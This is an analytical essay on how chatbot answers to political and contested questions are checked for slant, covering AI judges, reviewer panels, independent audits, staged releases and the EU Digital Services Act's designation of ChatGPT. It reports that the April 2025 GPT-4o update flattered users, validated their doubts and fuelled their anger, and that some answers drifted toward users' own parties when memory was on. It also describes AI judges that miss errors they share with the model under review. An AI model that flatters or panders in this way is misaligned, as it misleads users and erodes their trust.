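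Grok's results differed between tests. It was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's comparison and the exception in Sweden, while Westwood's American readers rated the models from its maker, xAI, as the second most left-leaning. These were different versions in different countries, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But a company that could choose which test to publish could pick the one that gave its model the reputation it wanted. For the minimum wage, it would be safer to use all three kinds of test: paired requests, ratings from readers, and a comparison with the positions of parties or economists.

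### When one model judges another

Models now do much of this grading, because people are too slow. Without an answer key, a model judge will mark a false claim as correct if it makes the same mistake as the model under review. Suppose a judge shares half of another model's mistakes and overlooks a tenth of the rest. It will approve 55 out of 100 wrong answers. If it shared none of the mistakes and still overlooked a tenth, it would approve 10.

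Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The paper's version of κ also uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

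Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the models' actual accuracy with a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model's actual accuracy was 51% and the smaller Qwen's was 41%.

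Some of that correlation arises because good judges resemble good models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. A company therefore cannot solve the problem just by forbidding a model to grade itself. In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They doubt that question difficulty explains the pattern, because harder questions produced only slightly more similarity. Kim and colleagues also found that shared errors affect AI judging.

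The judging experiment used models that are now old and questions with one right answer, and it could not prove that resemblance caused the higher scores. There is also evidence that models are biased when they judge political slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Both rates are very low, and the difference means that a model used as a judge could miss drift in one political direction more easily than in the other.

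In Anthropic's checks on its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent than people, which is true, but two judges with the same blind spot would also be consistent. If each judge approved 90% of pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and by the formula above, 92% agreement would give a κ of only 0.56.

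The Claude grader gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than Claude, so it did not simply favour its own family. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. People found this by reading the responses, which suggests that reviewers with limited time should read the answers on which judges from different companies disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree.

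### The bias of a central reviewer

Human reviewers also have leanings. When a single team approves a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, its preferences affect the answer given to all 120,000 people who ask that week. In a country with a hundred newspapers, an editor's preferences affect only one of them, and readers can buy another. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if they all follow the same instructions, because an instruction to treat "business groups" as the opposing side would slant all their work the same way.

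Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives are effectively left to decide the ideological direction of their models. The obvious alternative is an official definition of neutrality, but he sees a risk that this would lead to government censorship.

A panel of reviewers with different politics is a partial remedy. They rate an answer separately, before they can influence each other. If reviewers on both sides see the same slant, the company should change the answer. If each side thinks the answer favours the other, the dispute is probably about values, and the company can only make sure that the answer states both positions well. Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, similarly publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

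OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* reports feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These can reveal complaints that employees wouldn't think of, but the company can ignore the feedback unless it has committed to act on it. Panels are also expensive. Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his cost too much to run regularly. He suggested training models to predict the ratings of small panels, though he said in 2025 that models could not yet do this accurately. A panel shouldn't vote on facts, since a false belief can be popular with both sides.

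Outside auditors do not depend on the company's instructions, but until recently they had no good way to see what users receive. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes one. In the last days before the US midterm elections, 160 volunteers in five states installed a browser extension that put political questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. The extension asked every question four times from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated the slant of all four answers together, from −3 for the Democrats to +3 for the Republicans, without being told which ones used memory.

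With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Two answers always differ a little, even without memory, so the researchers also compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers without it. Memory added about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This is much less than the simulated conversations in *AI Pandering* might suggest, although the two studies measured different things. Individual answers can change much more than the average. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote made an outright recommendation, and the slant seemed to come from emphasis.

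The analysis is preliminary and had few volunteers, but its design avoids much of the problem with biased judges. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the left, the difference between memory on and memory off stays the same. The same method would work for answers about the minimum wage, by comparing those given before and after an update.

Published standards make audits easier. Anthropic released its questions and the instructions for its grader so that others could repeat the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how far outsiders can verify several companies' system cards. However, a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without improving it elsewhere. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some questions secret and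 replacing them regularly.

### What developers tell their models about influence

Companies also write guidelines for how a model should behave, which reviewers can use as a standard. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its models should not manipulate users, or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them. Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", to give no unsolicited political opinions and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus. A reason for restraint given in its constitution for Claude, a longer document about the model's values, is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

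These rules are sensible for questions of value, but harder to apply to facts. One trait that Anthropic published in 2025 has Claude believe it isn't its place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Taken literally, that would discourage Claude from correcting someone who believes no study has found job losses. Anthropic's guidelines also require accuracy, so presumably Claude should correct the claim and leave the conclusion to the user. Accurate answers change minds too, so a reviewer needs a way to tell good influence from bad, such as the comparison with organized public discussion in *DeliberationBench*.

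Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic says its system prompt makes a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged flattery when the company released a model that flattered its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

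By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. This probably encouraged agreement, because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

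Before release, the update did well in automated tests of the model's behaviour, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

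A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped. The test measured whether people liked the answers, and the fault was that the answers were aimed too much at pleasing people, so ten times as many users would have given the same misleading result with more confidence. User approval can also hide slant. If most people who ask about the minimum wage favour an increase, an answer that leans their way may get more approval than a fair one. Approval can reveal that an answer is confusing or rude, but it should not decide whether the answer is balanced.

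OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". These are good changes, but each depends on somebody knowing what to look for. The reversal also did not remove the underlying tendency towards sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

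### Releasing an answer in stages

A staged release limits the damage from a fault that earlier checks missed. The company gives a new version to 1% of users, looks for problems, and then gives it to more. Suppose an update introduces a false claim about the minimum wage, and the company takes four days to find and remove it. At 120,000 people a week, a full release would expose about 69,000 people to the claim, while a release to 1% would expose about 690.

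With so few readers, though, the company may not learn of the mistake. If one reader in 10,000 reports a wrong answer, 690 readers will most likely send no reports. General faults such as flattery are easier to find, because they appear in conversations on every subject, and even 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was 5 million people. To find a mistake on a particular contested question, the company has to look for it. It can ask the old and new versions the question a few hundred times each and have reviewers examine what changed. Before an election, it could also postpone updates that aren't urgent, as banks avoid changing their software during the Christmas shopping season.

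A company can reverse an update only if it keeps the old version running or ready to run, and doing so may bring back mistakes the update had fixed. Changing the system prompt is faster and narrower, as OpenAI found that weekend, but it can have side effects on other answers, so it also needs a quick check.

### People who have already read the answer

None of this helps someone who read the wrong answer on Friday and closed the window. OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic update, and the press reported them widely, but neither mentions contacting the people who had received its advice. The press might not cover a false claim about the minimum wage.

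A chatbot company could do more than a newspaper, because it often knows who received an answer. It could attach a correction to the old conversation, send a message, or have the model mention the correction the next time the user asks about wages. The last is the least intrusive, but the user might not ask until after the vote. All three require searching stored conversations for the false claim, which raises the privacy problem again. They also wouldn't reach people who were not logged in or who heard the claim from a friend.

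Corrections also work imperfectly. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a false claim after reading that it was wrong, especially if nothing replaces it, so a useful notice would explain what the research does show. Suppose that 2% of the 69,000 readers were misled, half of them see the notice, and half of those change their minds. The notice would then correct about 340 of the roughly 1,400 misled readers and interrupt tens of thousands who never believed the claim. If companies sent notices for every small mistake, people would soon stop reading them, so companies should probably reserve them for errors that could affect someone's health, money or vote.

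Slant is harder to correct afterwards than a factual error, because the company has no false sentence to withdraw. It could send people the arguments that the answer left out, but many would reasonably resent an unrequested political message. The best a company can do may be to publish a record of what it changed and why, so that journalists and researchers can judge whether the earlier answers favoured one side.

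A private correction needs review too. If it went to all 69,000 people in the week of a vote and overstated the job losses, it would repeat the original problem in the opposite direction, with less time left to fix it.

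## Laws that tie duties to the number of users

Companies have mostly decided for themselves which of these tests, panels and corrections to use. But the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to look for harm that their services could do to society, and to try to reduce it. The act places lighter duties on smaller social networks, marketplaces and other platforms, and only a few on other companies that carry or store other people's content online.

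That figure is about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The population has grown by only 2.7 million so far, according to the Commission's report on *the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The reasoning behind the threshold is that a service this large creates risks that differ in scope from those of a small one, and that its failures can hurt people in many countries and be hard to identify.

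### What the largest services must do

Under Article 33, the Commission designates each service that reaches the threshold, and the extra duties apply four months later. Article 34 requires the company to assess the systemic risks of its service once a year, and again before it adds a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The company has to consider each risk's severity and probability, so it can't rank risks by reach alone.

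Three of the listed risks concern opinion: harm to elections, to civic discourse (public debate) and to media pluralism (the variety of independent news sources). The rest include illegal content, public health and the safety of children. A false claim about the minimum wage just before a vote would count as a risk to an election, even though the claim is legal. A gradual narrowing of the range of opinion is not on the list, so a company could leave it out unless it chose to treat it as harm to civic discourse. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it should be treated that way, because a single coherent answer discourages people from comparing sources, which over time could distort how a society weighs arguments. This is plausible, but the experiments on the range of opinion have not yet found such an effect.

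Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as testing and changing its algorithms. It doesn't set a number of answers to check or a maximum error rate. Article 36 lets the Commission demand faster action in a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, so it doesn't cover an ordinary election.

Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year. The company also picks the auditor, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

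Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. It may matter most for chatbots, because outsiders normally cannot see other people's conversations. Researchers who have not been vetted have a right only to publicly accessible data, which includes almost no private conversations. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the German organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

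A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to *Searching for Answers* by Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi (Verfassungsblog, 2026). A chatbot company may replace its model several times in that period.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot that the Commission placed in the Digital Services Act's top tier.

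OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 31. The average rose by a sixth, to about 185.6 million, for the six months to September 30, according to OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. That is more than four times the threshold and about 41% of the EU's population.

The harder question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. The Act, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it answers questions partly by searching the web.

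Mast (2026) finds this defensible in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, because the definition doesn't depend on format and many people do use ChatGPT to search. He adds that legislators designed the Act for services that spread other people's content, whereas a chatbot also writes its own. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University takes this objection further in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. He argues that the Act assumes an essentially neutral intermediary with no editorial responsibility, and that a company whose model composes the answer doesn't obviously fit that description.

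Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that OpenAI could comply by letting people switch off ChatGPT's memory. That would keep stored chat histories from biasing its answers, but the model could still adapt to what a user reveals within a single conversation, as models did with the simulated partisans in *AI Pandering*. It is unclear whether Article 38 covers that kind of adaptation.

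### Conversations that do not search the web

ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some queries and answers others from the model's weights alone. Two neighbours who ask about a $20 minimum wage may therefore get answers produced in different ways. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries. If the Act covered only those queries, it would exclude more than half of ChatGPT's answers, including some to the same questions as the answers it covered.

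Nobody outside the Commission can yet say which parts of ChatGPT the decision covers. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked in February whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps. The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT as a whole and refers to powers to investigate "any related system". But on September 2, Mast noted that the Commission had not published the decision itself.

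Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which is a precedent against that reading. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because users do not control when the model searches and an answer the model gives without searching serves the same purpose as one from the web.

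Their view makes more sense for review, because a company that checked only the answers that used search would miss errors in the model's weights. A court ruling on the clothing retailer Zalando may help the Commission. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and argued that only about 30 million of its users counted. In September 2025 the EU's General Court accepted the Commission's figure of more than 83 million, because Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' goods from those who had not.

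### Two rules that do not start from a service's users

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates models as well as the services built on them. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model that took fewer, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its abilities and its number of registered end-users. The Annex sets no threshold for end-users, but it presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

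The leading companies' main models meet the computing test regardless of their user numbers, so user numbers matter mainly for a small, cheap model that becomes very popular. Covering such a model would be sensible because it could mislead many readers.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks to assess. A deliberate persuasion campaign fits that description, but an unintended slant in answers about the minimum wage fits it poorly.

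Mast hopes that the AI Act will deal with risks in the model while the DSA deals with the service as people use it. The AI Act's preamble allows for some overlap, and presumes that a model inside a designated service meets the Act's corresponding duties unless it creates significant risks that the DSA does not cover. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties still do not match neatly.

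In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should be a neutral tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas". The order's example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier could show that it met the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results, which might include developers' own bias tests.

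The order applies the same standard whether fifty officials use a model or half a million do. It places no duty on a company that sells nothing to the government, however many members of the public rely on its chatbot. It may still affect the public indirectly if a company trains one model for both the government and the public.

The order also sets a standard for the content of answers, which the DSA largely avoids. The Commission describes the DSA as "content agnostic", meaning that it sets procedures and leaves other laws to define what is illegal. Under the European approach, OpenAI would need to show that it had looked for slant in its answers about the minimum wage and acted on what it found. Under the American approach, the answers themselves would need to be neutral, and careful reviewers can disagree about whether they are. An official standard that uses one side's ideas as its example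 of dogma is also unlikely to persuade that side.

European enforcement is also exposed to politics. Schaal and colleagues note that the Commission is both a political body and the only enforcer of the rules for the top tier, and suggest that independent oversight might protect its cases from outside pressure. The same concern applies when the Commission has to judge whether a chatbot's answers have harmed an election.

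### How well a user threshold works

A major advantage of the threshold is that it depends on a single number, which companies publish at least twice a year and regulators can question. It can also work quickly. The online retailer Shein began hosting other sellers in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million users the following February, and the Commission designated it two months later. ChatGPT was designated ten months after OpenAI reported 120.4 million search users in October 2025, because the Commission first had to decide what kind of service it was.

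The Zalando case shows that counting users is less objective than it looks. The company's count was below the threshold, while the Commission's was nearly twice the threshold. All the extra duties depended on which count was right.

A service also takes on all of these duties at once when it reaches the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, had 46.6 million users. With 4% fewer users, it would have had none of these duties. Schaal and colleagues report estimates that meeting them costs one large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. If every service paid the higher figure regardless of size, the annual cost would be almost €6 per user at the threshold and €1.40 per user for ChatGPT search.

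Some jump in duties is reasonable, because an audit has start-up costs that would be wasteful for a tiny service. Making every duty proportional to users would be excessive, because under the simplest assumptions review effort should grow only with the logarithm of reach. But lawmakers could have used more than one step, such as a short risk assessment at 10 million users and a full audit at 45 million. The Commission's supervisory fee already rises with a service's number of users, according to its fee rules on EUR-Lex.

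More fundamentally, the threshold measures how many people use a service, not how many receive a particular answer. It treats a question that 18,000 people in the EU ask in a month the same as one that 18 million ask, so any difference in review depends on the company's risk assessment. It also counts a person who asks once a month the same as one who asks fifty times a day. A regulator could partly fill this gap by asking designated companies to report how many people received answers to the most common contested questions.

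A six-month average can also hide a surge. A chatbot with 30 million users in five months and 100 million in the month of an election would average under 42 million and would not be designated. The count also covers the whole EU, while elections are mostly national. Only four member states (Germany, France, Italy and Spain) have more than 45 million inhabitants, so everyone in Poland could rely on one chatbot without bringing it into the top tier.

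The Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains that companies also publish a separate figure for each service. Suppose ten chatbots with 20 million users each run on the same model. Together they could repeat the same error to up to 200 million people, but none would reach the threshold. The DSA covers a model if it is built into a service that the Commission has already designated, as AI Overviews are in Google Search. Only the AI Act would place extra duties on the model that the ten chatbots share, and the model's developer may not know what system prompts or web sources the ten companies have added.

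Legal scholars disagree more about how the threshold affects competition than about whether large services need closer supervision. Schaal and colleagues compare the threshold with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which applies to companies of every size. One study they cite found that the GDPR cut the profits of small IT firms by 12.1% and those of large ones by 4.6%. A threshold spares small firms that burden, though Schaal and colleagues accept that the added cost at 45 million users could still discourage new competitors. Amazon challenged the threshold on different grounds, arguing in court that an online shop does not pose systemic risks merely because it is large. The General Court rejected its challenge in November 2025.

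A threshold can also put a large company at a disadvantage against smaller rivals. MLex has asked how much the duties might delay new models in ChatGPT, at least in Europe, while competitors remain free to release theirs. Some delay might be worthwhile, because an assessment before release could have caught the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but only if OpenAI had recognized in advance that the update might have a critical effect.

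The Commission judged the threshold "well calibrated" in November 2025. It added that it might have to reconsider the Act's definitions of platforms and search engines because of generative AI at its next review, due by November 2027. By then OpenAI should have completed at least one risk assessment, and Mast expects other chatbots that search the web to follow once they have enough users.
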